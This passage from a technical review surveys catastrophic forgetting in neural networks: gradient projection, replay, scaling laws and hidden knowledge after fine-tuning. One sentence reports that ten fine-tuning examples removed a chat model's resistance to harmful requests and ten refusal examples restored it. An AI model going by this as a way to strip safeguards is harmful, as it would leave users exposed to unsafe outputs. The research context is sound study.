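OGD gives the same answer in this network, because the gradient of the output is the input (1, 1). In larger layers the two methods differ. GPM protects the old input directions for every unit in a layer, including units the old tasks do not use. This blocks some updates that would not affect the old tasks, but a layer with n inputs never needs more than n stored vectors of n numbers each, however many tasks the network learns.

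Adam's rescaling can turn a projected gradient back into the protected directions, so Anthes and colleagues project twice, once before Adam computes its step and once after. Duncker and colleagues applied projection to recurrent networks in 2020, and in 2021 Kao and colleagues combined it with natural gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the model's predictions.

### The free space runs out

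After the two-weight network has learned its second task, the stored inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 0), which span the whole plane, so the network can't learn anything more. For example, a third task that requires w2 = 0.3 has a pull of (0, 0.3) at the weights (1, 0), and the projection reduces it to zero. No weights solve all three tasks, so protecting the old ones is the right choice here, but the projection would also block a compromise among the three.

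In a larger layer the same thing happens gradually, because the stored space can only grow. Suppose a layer has 512 inputs, the first task uses 400 directions and each later task adds 20. After six tasks, 12 free directions remain. Similar tasks add fewer directions, so the free directions last longer, but then most of each new input lies in the space M already covers, so the projection removes most of the gradient.

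Scaled Gradient Projection (SGP; Saha and Roy, 2023) relaxes the rule. It gives each stored direction an importance between 0 and 1, higher for directions with larger singular values, and removes only that fraction of the gradient's component along the direction. With an importance of 0.9 in the two-weight network, the first update is proportional to (0.275, −0.225) instead of (0.25, −0.25). Training ends near (1, 0.09), where the old task's loss is 0.004, compared with 0.125 without projection.

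Like the spring, this grading lets through more of the change in flatter directions. But the spring limits how far the weights move, while scaling only slows them down, so how much SGP protects earlier tasks depends on how long training runs. If the third task trains with an importance of 0.9 in both directions, its gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size, but with ten times as many steps the weights still reach (1, 0.3) and break the first task.

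Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026), in *Learning in the Null Space*, build the restriction into the update instead of projecting each gradient. Their method, NESS, decomposes a layer's inputs from earlier tasks and uses the directions with the smallest singular values as the columns of a fixed matrix U. The weight change is VUᵀ, and training adjusts only V, which starts at zero. The change therefore stays in the space that U spans whichever optimizer is used, and needs no further projection. After each task, NESS merges the change into the weights.

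NESS counts a direction as free if its singular value is at most a set fraction of the size of the old inputs (the square root of their total energy). Fractions of 0.001 and 0.0005 worked best. At 0.001, each free direction holds at most a millionth of the old energy. Even so, Pham and colleagues found that nearly all directions in some layers were free (V had nearly full rank), so old inputs there must occupy few directions. Setting the fraction too high caused heavy forgetting, while setting it too low made new tasks hard to learn. NESS also needs earlier tasks' inputs to find the free directions, though it doesn't retrain on them. The paper's derivation uses these inputs, but its pseudocode collects inputs from the new task's data instead, which would protect the wrong directions.

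Pham and colleagues compared methods on image classification, with five random seeds each. The table shows the average final accuracy over all tasks and, in brackets, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks since the network learned them, in percentage points. TRGP selects related earlier tasks and rescales the network's weights along their directions.

| Method | CIFAR-100 photographs, 10 tasks | Five different datasets | MiniImageNet photographs, 20 tasks |
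|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 71.6% (−0.3) | 90.6% (−1.2) | 63.6% (−1.4) |
| SGP | 76.0% (−1.2) | 90.5% (−1.8) | 64.5% (−0.5) |
| TRGP | 75.2% (+0.1) | 92.8% (−0.1) | 62.7% (−1.2) |
| NESS | 72.5% (0.0) | 90.2% (−0.6) | 63.7% (+0.4) |

NESS forgot less than GPM on all three benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, it forgot about as much as TRGP and slightly less than SGP, but its accuracy was 3.5 points below SGP's because SGP learned each task better. On MiniImageNet, a projection method that also blends training images and searches for flat minima reached 68.6% accuracy, almost five points above NESS. When forgetting is already down to a point or two, protecting earlier tasks more strictly can improve accuracy only slightly.

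### Projecting in terms of predictions

OGD treats every direction in weight space alike, although a short step in one direction can change the model's predictions more than a long step in another. The Fisher information matrix F measures this sensitivity. For a small step v, ½vᵀFv approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much probability distributions differ) between the predictions before and after the step. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by F⁻¹ so that step size is measured by the change in predictions.

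The order of operations matters when a method combines this rescaling with projection. Garg and colleagues report that Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati (2025) projected the gradient in ordinary weight space, then multiplied it by the inverse Fisher matrix, and found that performance got worse. The two-weight network suggests why. The projected update (0.25, −0.25) leaves the old task's sum unchanged, but if the rescaling halves the step on the second weight, the update becomes (0.25, −0.125), which changes the sum.

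Garg and colleagues' own method, FOPNG, uses the Fisher matrices in the projection itself. It is designed to make updates orthogonal to the old gradients, with angles measured using the old tasks' Fisher matrix, and it sets the size of each step by how much the step changes the new task's predictions. They use only the diagonal of each Fisher matrix to keep the computation manageable.

The published formula doesn't strictly achieve this orthogonality. In a network with one weight and one stored gradient, a projection should block every update, but the formula does so only if the new task's Fisher value is exactly 1. The fixed step size also scales up whatever is left after the subtraction, including any part that should have been zero. The method's results are therefore evidence for this particular update rule, and only indirectly for exact Fisher orthogonality.

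Garg and colleagues compared FOPNG with OGD, ordinary optimizers and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks. Each comparison used five runs. FOPNG clearly beat OGD on four of the five benchmarks and had the highest accuracy on three of them, although EWC did about as well on digits that rotate by 10° from task to task. FOPNG again led on ten tasks of CIFAR-100 photographs, with EWC close behind, but did poorly when each task shuffled the pixels differently. The natural gradient without projection did poorly on most benchmarks, so the projection matters. Garg and colleagues plot these accuracies but do not tabulate them, so the exact margins are unclear. FOPNG took 40% to 80% longer to train than EWC or OGD, and still stored 80 gradients per task.

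### Cheaper bookkeeping

*FOGO* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) is an optimizer that reduces what has to be stored. It starts from Muon's update, whose singular values are roughly equal, and multiplies each row by a fixed random matrix to get a much shorter vector. This roughly preserves the distances between rows. FOGO then groups the short vectors that keep recurring and stores the centre of each group. At the end of a task it freezes the important centres, and in later tasks it subtracts the part of each update that overlaps with them.

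Nguyen and colleagues tested FOGO on images of seven kinds of object in four styles, presented one style after another: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They started with a network already trained on a large collection of photographs and averaged the results over three different orders of the styles.

| Optimizer | Extra memory | Final accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
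| Adam | under 0.1 MB | 83.3% | 15.5 points |
| Muon | under 0.1 MB | 87.8% | 9.4 points |
| FOGO | 0.55 MB | 87.9% | 6.8 points |
| Adam with stored old images | 57.4 MB | 87.5% | 9.8 points |

FOGO forgot less than Adam with replay and used about a hundredth of the memory. It also forgot less than Muon, but its final accuracy was at most 0.1 points higher, so it must have learned new tasks somewhat less well. In a different test, a network learned CIFAR-10 photographs two classes at a time with stored examples. Muon reached 31.0% accuracy, and FOGO's way of scaling the updates raised this to 40.8% by itself. The stored directions added about five points more, so roughly two thirds of the gain came from the scaling.

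FOGO's memory saving disappears in strict sequential training. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a few stored directions are enough if later data, or a pretrained network, keep the old abilities roughly in place. Otherwise, the method has to protect a whole subspace, so it stores the main directions of each layer's updates at full size, up to half as many as the layer has input directions. Each row of a layer's gradient is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, so this space is close to the one GPM stores. The cap guarantees some room for later tasks, but once a layer reaches it, FOGO can't protect any new directions there. On ten tasks of CIFAR-100, this version reached 72.05% against 70.67% for GPM, with 13.5 MB of memory against 12.9 MB. The lead is small, about one standard deviation of FOGO's results over four seeds (1.33 points).

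FOGO's advantage was clearer on a larger model. Nguyen and colleagues trained small add-on modules in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on ten types of question in sequence. FOGO's average accuracy was 62.5%, while Muon's was 60.9%. Total forgetting over the ten tasks was 7.1 points for FOGO and 17.4 for Muon.

FOGO also works during ordinary training, where a common group of examples can raise the loss on a rare one. Let p_D and p_R be the two groups' shares of the data, and g_D and g_R their gradients. Even with the whole dataset in every batch, a small step raises the rare group's loss if

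g_R · g_D < −(p_R/p_D)‖g_R‖²

In a CIFAR-10 test of FOGO, five of the ten classes kept only a tenth of their examples, so p_R/p_D was 0.1. If the gradients are equally long, a cosine below −0.1 between them is enough to cause harm. FOGO improved accuracy on both rare and common classes by 2 to 3 points over Adam and Muon. In pretraining a small GPT-2 model, it lowered the loss faster than they did over the first 30,000 of 100,000 steps, but all three optimizers ended at about the same loss.

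### Protecting the output side

GPM restricts which inputs a weight change ΔW can respond to. A weight change can also be harmless, to first order, if it changes the layer's output only in directions that don't affect the old output. The first-order change in the old output is sᵀΔWx, where x is the old input to the layer and s is the old output's sensitivity to each of the layer's output units. This is zero if ΔWx = 0, which is GPM's condition, or if sᵀΔW = 0.

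Anthes and colleagues tested the output-side condition in a linear network with one hidden layer of 11 units. The network learned the digits 0 to 4, then 5 to 9, with a separate output layer, or readout, for each task. They froze the old readout after the first task. This readout has five output units, so it responds to at most five directions of hidden activity, called its range. Activity in the other six or more directions, its null space, doesn't affect its output. They split every update to the hidden weights into a part that changes activity in the range and a part that changes activity in the null space. They multiplied the first part by α and the second by β, and tried 33 values of each between 0 and 1.

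With β at 1, reducing α raised accuracy on the old digits. At α = 0, the network remembered them about as well as a network with frozen hidden weights, and it learned the new digits as well as an unrestricted network. Reducing β as well slowed learning of the new digits and did not improve accuracy on the old ones. The projection did not impair learning of the new digits because at least six of the 11 directions were still available for a second task with five classes. Two five-class readouts can take up ten directions, which would have left very little room for a third task.

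Anthes and colleagues repeated the experiment in a deep network with ten convolutional layers, trained on two sets of five photograph classes. They estimated the protected directions of every layer from the old task's gradients. Blocking updates in those directions preserved performance on the old task almost completely and slightly reduced it on the new one. Also restricting the remaining directions reduced performance on the new task far more. Reducing α without setting it to zero did not steadily reduce the change in activity that the old readout detects. Anthes and colleagues suggest that the network can find solutions that use the protected directions even at a much lower learning rate, which is the weakness of scaled projection described above.

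In the same study, increasing EWC's penalty restricted hidden activity in both the range and the null space, which reduced plasticity. In another test on 11 tasks, methods that stored old examples allowed large changes in both spaces and still preserved performance on the first task. The stored examples show which parts of the range the old data occupy, so the network can safely use the rest.

### Why new updates hit the steepest directions

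Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that a new task's updates line up with the directions in which the old task's loss rises most steeply. Random updates would do little damage, since a trained network has few such directions. About 10% of the squared length of the new task's first update lay in the steepest 0.06% of directions, compared with about 0.06% for a random update. This happened in several types of network, and even when the old task was classifying photographs and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences.

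They call this adversarial alignment, because the updates resemble an attack on the weakest points of the old knowledge. Their alignment score is the curvature along the update divided by the average curvature over all directions, so a random update scores about 1. For a network that has fully learned its old task,

forgetting ≈ ½ × alignment × ‖δ‖² × average curvature

In ordinary training, the score was around 1,000, so the old loss rose about a thousand times as much as after random updates of the same length.

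New-task gradients interfere with the old task because of the weights learned on the old task. In a deep linear network, let F be the product of the weight matrices below a given layer and B the product of those above it. For a new input z with output error e, the layer's gradient is (Bᵀe)(Fz)ᵀ. A change ΔW to that layer changes the output for an old input x by BΔWFx. If training on the old task has left F and B strong in only a few directions, they concentrate the new gradient in those directions, whatever the new data are. The old output is also most sensitive to weight changes in these directions.

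Peng and colleagues derive a lower bound on the alignment of the first update. For L layers of width n and an old task that uses r equally strong directions, the bound is roughly Ln/(2r) when there are two or more layers. With three layers of width 784 and ten directions, the alignment is at least about 118. A single layer has no layers above or below it, so the bound falls to one half, which is no alignment. The derivation assumes linear layers, a well-trained old task with weight decay, and a new task made by randomly rotating the old inputs. It covers only the first training step, but Peng and colleagues also measured strong alignment in nonlinear networks over the first 80 steps.

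The alignment has an input side and an output side, and GPM and similar methods remove only the input side. In the first layer, F is the identity, so all of the alignment comes from B. This doesn't contradict GPM's proof, because ΔWx is exactly zero only for inputs that lie entirely in the stored space. The cutoff leaves out a small part of each old input, and the update maps that part to the output units the old task depends on most. In Peng and colleagues' measurements, input-side projection reduced the alignment from about 1,000 to about 100.

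The backGP fix adds a projection on the output side. After each task, it collects the gradients of the old loss with respect to each layer's outputs, finds their main directions and removes those from later updates as well. If each projection alone leaves a tenth of the harmful part of an update, the two together leave about a hundredth.

They tested this on three benchmarks with ConvNeXt, a modern image network. They also added spectral regularization, which pushes the singular values of each weight matrix towards 1 and helps the network learn new tasks. The results for 20 tasks of CIFAR-100 with GPM as the base were:

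| Method | Accuracy just after learning each task | Final accuracy | Change on earlier tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 88.08% | 69.95% | −18.14 |
| GPM + regularization | 92.45% | 77.56% | −14.89 |
| GPM + regularization + backGP | 90.10% | 89.75% | −0.35 |

Peng and colleagues report that forgetting fell by 10.8 percentage points and accuracy rose by 12.7, averaged over three projection methods and three benchmarks. These gains include the benefit of the regularization. Adding backGP to networks that already had the regularization reduced forgetting by 8.1 points and raised accuracy by 5.9.

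GPM lost 18 points in the first row, although no forgetting was reported for its original version on 20 CIFAR-100 tasks with an older network. That network reached only 72.5% on each task, so it had learned less to begin with. Low forgetting in one network doesn't guarantee low forgetting in a more capable one. Even the table's best result relied on more than projection. Peng and colleagues froze all biases, normalization parameters and small layers after the first task, because the projections don't protect them. They also froze one linear layer in every block; without this, the baseline methods still forgot catastrophically. Each task also had its own output layer, so new classes never competed directly with old ones.

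### The price in plasticity

Two-sided projection blocks many harmless changes. In the earlier example of a layer of 512 by 512 weights, where the old tasks use 400 input directions and 300 output directions, 54% of the weight directions are free. Input-side projection keeps only 22%. Two-sided projection keeps only changes that avoid both the old inputs and the old outputs, which leaves 112 × 212 = 23,744 directions, or 9% of the total. It gives up most of the exact null space to guard against the errors that the cutoffs leave.

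The measured loss of accuracy is much smaller than one would expect from this count. Across Peng and colleagues' nine comparisons, adding backGP reduced accuracy just after learning by about 2 points on average. The largest loss was 4.3 points, with GPM on 200 photograph classes split into 25 tasks. The networks could evidently learn most of each task in the remaining directions, and they retained far more of it than they did without backGP.

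Hu and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning*, measured the same trade-off in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They trained it on eight tasks in sequence, from science questions to reading text in images. They froze the language model and gave each task its own small module that generated extra input vectors. The tasks shared only one trainable part, the projector, whose two layers convert image features into the language model's input format. After each task, they updated a running average of the outer products of each projector layer's inputs. They then stored the directions that held 99% of the inputs' energy and removed those directions from later gradients.

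| Training | Accuracy just after learning each task | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With projection | 68.05% | 67.48% |
| Without projection | 69.01% | 64.86% |

Projection lowered scores by about one point while the model was learning but reduced later forgetting by 3.6 points, a net gain of 2.6. Half of the gain came from one task, ImageNet classification, which finished at 94.2% with projection and 83.6% without it. The last two tasks, which were followed by little or no further training, finished 0.9 and 0.3 points lower with projection. The setup was mild because the projector's learning rate was a tenth of the rate for the task-specific modules, so the shared weights changed slowly even without projection.

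## When can a language model learn something new without forgetting?

Gradient projection needs a record of the directions that the old tasks use. Replay instead mixes old examples into training on the new task. This resembles a theory of memory, described in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, in which the hippocampus stores an experience quickly and the cortex learns it gradually, interleaved with others.

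The text a language model learned from is often not public or too large to store, but the model can generate text like it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that this generated text protects against forgetting roughly as well as the real data does, as long as the model has enough spare capacity.

### Replay as a restoring force

Their training loss has two parts:

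L = L_new + λ·L_replay

L_new is the ordinary next-token prediction loss on the new text, and λ sets how strongly training protects the old abilities. L_replay was usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of a frozen copy of the original model and those of the model in training, measured on old or generated text. It penalises any change in the predictions, even one that corrects a mistake.

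Like mixture training, the penalty resists changes that move the old predictions. It is zero at the original weights, and the resistance grows the further the old predictions move. With λ = 10, the value in several of the paper's runs, the old and new tasks are balanced as in a mixture where the new task has a share of 1/11, or about 9%.

Marek and colleagues also tried the next-token loss on the replayed text. If the original model generated that text, the two versions of L_replay have the same gradient on average, but the next-token version is noisier. Its gradient at each position favours whichever token the model happened to sample, and at the original weights these gradients cancel only over many samples. The KL penalty averages over the whole vocabulary at each position, so its gradient at the original weights is exactly zero for every example. It therefore resists changes in the model's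 behaviour on the old tasks without, at first, adding the old-task noise that can slow the learning of a rare task in ordinary mixture training.

In the simplest test, a model with 2 million weights learned to add, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, in that order. With standard training, learning each new task destroyed its ability to do the earlier ones. When the researchers froze a copy of the model before each task and mixed examples generated by that copy into the training data, the model could still do all four.

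A larger run pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With standard fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot much of the general text. Forgetting was lowest with the KL penalty, using real or generated replay, and only slightly higher with the next-token loss. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices, the model learned less and forgot more. But every method used a learning rate of 0.00001, and LoRA usually trains at higher rates, so the LoRA comparison is weaker than the others.

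Chat models raise a further difficulty, because they have learned to answer prompts, and no one knows which prompts would cover everything they can do. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, and it wrote things like the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and Python code. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Standard fine-tuning lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty almost eliminated this drop, both with the generated text and with public text from another model's training data. Training with the next-token loss on that public text caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model then had to learn another new distribution.

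### How much replay is enough?

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on many kinds of text, with 0 to 5% of the training examples coming from the pretraining data. Across 1,500 runs, the rise in the loss on pretraining text followed

rise = A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)·N)^α + E

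Here D is the number of new tokens, N is the number of weights, p is the replay share, and the constants depend on the kind of text. In this formula, replay has the same effect on forgetting as a larger model. For arXiv papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so a replay share of 1% has the same effect as 6.4 times as many weights and cuts the first term to a quarter of its size. For mathematics problems, which differ more from the pretraining text, B is 9,135 and the same share cuts the term to about 1/28 of its size. Replay had little effect on how well the models learned the new text.

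It is surprising that 1% is enough, because so little replay pulls the weights back only weakly. Along any one direction, it halves the displacement the new task needs only where the old task's curvature is about 99 times the new task's. But Peng and colleagues found that new-task updates concentrate in exceptionally steep directions, where even a weak pull is enough. If some weights solve both tasks, as (1, 0) does in the two-weight network, the replay share affects how long training takes to reach them but not where it ends. Stopping each run at its lowest validation loss on the new text, as Bethune and colleagues did, also limited the damage.

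*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. It cites an experiment by Kotha and Liang in which replay also made learning the new task up to 2.06 times as data-efficient. But models pretrained on the new domain kept their advantage over models pretrained without it at every replay setting.

### When the model is already full

Replaying old data can preserve a model's old predictions, but it can't increase how much the model can store. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on mixtures of English and Spanish until its loss stopped falling. No mixture gave a low loss on both languages. Earlier estimates suggest that a language model stores 2 to 4 bits per weight, so this one could hold at most about 3 megabytes.

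Learning in the Null Space then fine-tuned two English-trained versions of a small model on Spanish with the KL penalty. One had seen 20 tokens per weight in pretraining, roughly the amount that minimises the compute needed to reach a given loss, and the other had seen 17,000, or 100 billion tokens in all. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The overtrained model got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, and λ only determined how much. Training on both languages from the start ran into the same kind of limit, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the trade-off.

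Developers of small models often train them far beyond 20 tokens per weight, in some cases up to 60,000, to make them as capable as possible for their size. These overtrained models have the least room for later learning.

A sweep over penalty strengths gave similar results. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the small and overtrained models forgot less but failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data. This agrees with the linear encoder of Huang and colleagues, where a full network can add a feature only by dropping a weaker one.

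Marek and colleagues also compared models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss, and the larger ones forgot less. But larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so they had also trained on fewer tokens per weight. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and lighter training, though both should leave more free capacity. In a second comparison, with mathematics as the new task, larger models again forgot less at equal pretraining loss, with or without replay, but adding replay reduced forgetting far more than increasing size did. The researchers used size and pretraining loss as proxies for free capacity and didn't measure curvature or stored information. Most of their models had at most 46 million weights and learned a single new task.

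### Does a larger model forget less?

The best-known early evidence comes from image models. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, pretrained networks on 14 million photographs, then fine-tuned them on five classes of small images and afterward on five others. A transformer with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5 points of accuracy on the first five classes, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a point. Networks trained from scratch forgot more, and making them larger didn't clearly reduce the forgetting.

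Pretrained networks also represented different classes in more nearly orthogonal directions than networks trained from scratch. The average overlap between classes from different tasks, where 0 means orthogonal, was 0.47 in a pretrained 101-layer network and 0.91 in the same network trained from scratch. Larger pretrained networks had less overlap. This fits the idea that larger models have more unused directions, but the evidence is a correlation.

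The same study found much more forgetting of the pretraining task. The table shows accuracy on the original photographs, which are sorted into about 26,000 categories, before and after fine-tuning. ResNet200 is a convolutional network.

| Model | Weights | Before | After fine-tuning on small photographs | After fine-tuning on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest transformer | 5.7M | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
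| Middle transformer | 19.6M | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
| Largest transformer | 86.7M | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| ResNet200 | 62.6M | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

Larger transformers forgot much less than smaller ones. But ResNet200 was more than ten times as large as the smallest transformer and still forgot almost everything it had learned before training on house numbers, so the number of weights alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets.

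Ramasesh and colleagues found no sign that longer pretraining made forgetting worse. This may not contradict the overtraining result, because they measured how well a network kept a fine-tuned task, while Marek and colleagues measured how well it kept its pretraining. The image models Ramasesh and colleagues tested may also never have come close to filling their capacity.

A linear model shows how extra weights can help. Goldfarb and Hand (2022), in *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*, study a network with p weights that learns a task from n examples, then learns the same task with all its inputs rotated at random. The second task can change the weights only within the n-dimensional space that its inputs span, which contains on average a fraction n/p of the first solution's squared length. With many more weights than examples, the second task therefore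 overwrites very little of that solution. They prove that, with high probability,

rise in the first task's error ≤ (66·√(n/p) + 12/(pγ)) × untrained error

where γ measures the strength of the signal in the inputs. The second term is usually small. The first falls below 1, and so guarantees that some learning survives, only when p is more than 4,356 times n. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size. In simulations with 100 examples, the harm already shrank as p grew to 2,000. Goldfarb and Hand (2025), in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*, add a proof that the first task is well learned to begin with, so the bound on forgetting isn't low merely because there was little to forget.

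Randomly rotated tasks are close to a best case, because they share almost no directions, while real tasks share many.

Later results are mixed on whether larger language models forget less. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights forgot much less than one with 0.5 billion on every pair of languages. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights had the same trade-off between learning science questions and keeping earlier abilities. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities, although smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists an earlier study in which larger models forgot more.

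Spare capacity doesn't prevent forgetting unless something directs the updates into it, as the two-weight network showed. A larger model trained without replay may forget because nothing directs its updates this way, which would explain why the results for model size vary so much and why replay helps more than size does.

### Slow and careful, or fast with replay

A low learning rate also reduces forgetting, but it makes training take longer. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million weights to the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them at different learning rates until they reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower fine-tuning rates led to less forgetting, as did higher pretraining rates, which tend to leave a model in a flatter part of the loss. Once the fine-tuning rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps and no longer reduced forgetting.

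The earlier noise calculation for a flat direction predicts this pattern. To reach a fixed target, the learning rate η times the number of steps must be about constant. The steady pull then moves the weights the same distance whatever the learning rate, while the variance of the random displacement shrinks in proportion to η. Lowering the learning rate therefore reduces the damage from noise but not the damage from the pull.

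Replay reduces the second kind of damage by counteracting the pull. In their timing test, Marek and colleagues put old and new sequences in the same batch and trained on one next-token loss, the simplest form of mixture training. The models could learn Spanish at a high learning rate, in far fewer steps, without most of the forgetting that such rates otherwise cause. Replay saved computing time even though part of every batch was old text.

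### Overwritten or only harder to reach?

So far, forgetting has meant a higher loss or a lower score, but we can't tell from either whether training has destroyed what the model knew. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call a drop in performance spurious forgetting if the underlying knowledge remains. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

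They then retrained copies of the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the test half returned to nearly 100% for a copy taken at step 150 and to 96% for one taken at the end. Retraining had not included those questions, so the model must have kept the answers. In a more extreme case involving safety, training on ten examples that changed how Llama-2-7B-Chat described itself cut its resistance to harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training on ten examples of refusals restored it to about 99%.

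In the biography model, the first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier training on question answering. The later steps changed the lower layers in directions nearly orthogonal to that space. The two tasks therefore seem to have conflicted mainly in the directions that control how the model answers a question, and much less in those that store the facts. Zheng and colleagues use the term null space in a different sense. Their theory assumes that each weight change produces outputs at right angles to those the layer already produces. Such a change can still alter the old outputs, so it can do harm even though the old information remains recoverable.

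They compared several remedies on the biographies:

| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| New task only | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Penalty on moving important weights | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Gradient projection | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| Replay of generated examples | 18.9% | 99.9% |
| Freezing the bottom layers | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

The projection here removed one average direction of damage, estimated from ten trial runs whose directions agreed poorly. It is therefore a weaker test of projection than methods that protect all the old inputs. Fewer than 20% of the generated replay examples passed checks for format, duplication and agreement with the real data, so the poor result for generated replay may not contradict Marek and colleagues. A sample of ordinary text exercises a general ability such as writing English, but protecting separate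 facts about 100,000 people requires samples that state those facts correctly.

### Facts written one after another

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts in sequence, without replay. By the end, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts when they trained each fact by repeating one sentence, but 46% when they used 24 varied examples per fact.

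How well the model kept an earlier fact depended mainly on how O'Neill and colleagues trained the later ones. In a separate test, they trained the model on one fact, then on ten more. When they used repeated sentences for the later facts, accuracy on the first fact was 9.0% or 7.8%, depending on how they had trained the first fact. When they used varied examples, it was 47.8% or 44.2%. This fits the view that damage depends on the new update's size and direction. They didn't control for size, though, and repeated sentences moved the weights further, so varied examples may have helped partly because they produced smaller updates.

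O'Neill and colleagues also checked whether the lost facts had left a trace. In 54 cases where the model failed every question about a repeated fact, they measured the log-probability it gave to a sentence stating that fact. A median of 69% of the original gain remained. Because the scale is logarithmic, the drop in probability is larger than that figure suggests. If writing the fact had raised the log-probability by 10 nats, the sentence would still be about 1,000 times likelier than before the fact was written, but 22 times less likely than just after. About 69% of the wrong answers contained a fact the model had learned later, so newer facts often replaced older ones. The log-probabilities suggest that a trace survived, but they didn't show that the model could recover the answers.

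The study also tested whether keeping successive updates orthogonal would help. A penalty on overlap between the input directions of the add-on matrices cut the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, but accuracy on application and reasoning questions rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%, too little to establish a benefit. Even without the penalty, the overlap was close to the 0.006 expected from random directions in layers of this width. The penalty also compared the updates with each other rather than with the activity that old questions produce. Two orthogonal updates can both respond to the same question, so this result doesn't test whether protecting the old inputs would work.

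After training on twenty facts with varied examples, the model's average score on unrelated tests also fell, from 81.0% to 62.3%. It could still use a fact stated in the prompt, with 77% accuracy.

### One shared direction

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how a model can lose access to many facts at once. They pretrained a transformer on two sets of invented people, A and B. A's attributes came from one half of the possible answers and B's from the other. They then trained the model on new people whose answers came only from B's half. Its recall of A's attributes collapsed, partly recovered although A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

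Facts of the same kind share much of their internal representation, because prompts such as "The hometown of ..." look alike. Suppose a fraction α of each representation is common to all facts. A gradient step on the new facts then moves the hidden state h of every old fact by about the same amount:

dh/dt ≈ −α × (average error signal from the new facts)

Since all the new answers lie in one half of the list, their errors push the hidden states in the same direction. This common shift moves every prediction towards that half but barely changes the differences between the old facts. Later, each new fact needs its own distinct representation. Normalization keeps the total length of a hidden state fixed, so a large common shift leaves little room for the distinct part, and training shrinks the shift again. The old facts then become readable, except for the damage that has built up in each one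 separately.

Subtracting the average shift from the transformer's outputs removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on new facts. When the new facts were about people with random attributes, recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered. When they were about real products, whose type hints at their maker, recall never recovered, because the shared direction kept helping with the new answers. In both cases, removing the strongest single direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit made the model lose some new facts, but at equal accuracy on new facts, the edited model recalled more old ones than the unedited model.

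Old and new facts do compete here, but for a single direction that they all share. Losing that direction keeps the model from recalling thousands of facts, but doesn't use up the capacity that stores them. The slow decline is more like the competition described in earlier sections, in which new facts gradually disturb the representations of particular old ones. If much of the early damage lies along a few shared directions, that may also explain why a little replay or ten examples can reverse so much of it.

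### How long does hidden knowledge last?

A model can still lose hidden knowledge if training continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar, then trained them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the other rules, but they could still interpret them in a prompt until they had trained for orders of magnitude more steps.

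Models stopped using the deleted rules after a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, as expected from a steady pull. They lost the representations of those rules after a time proportional to 1/η², as expected from a random walk, whose distance after T steps grows as η√T. Dividing the learning rate by three therefore makes the new behaviour take three times as long to learn and the old representations take nine times as long to disappear.

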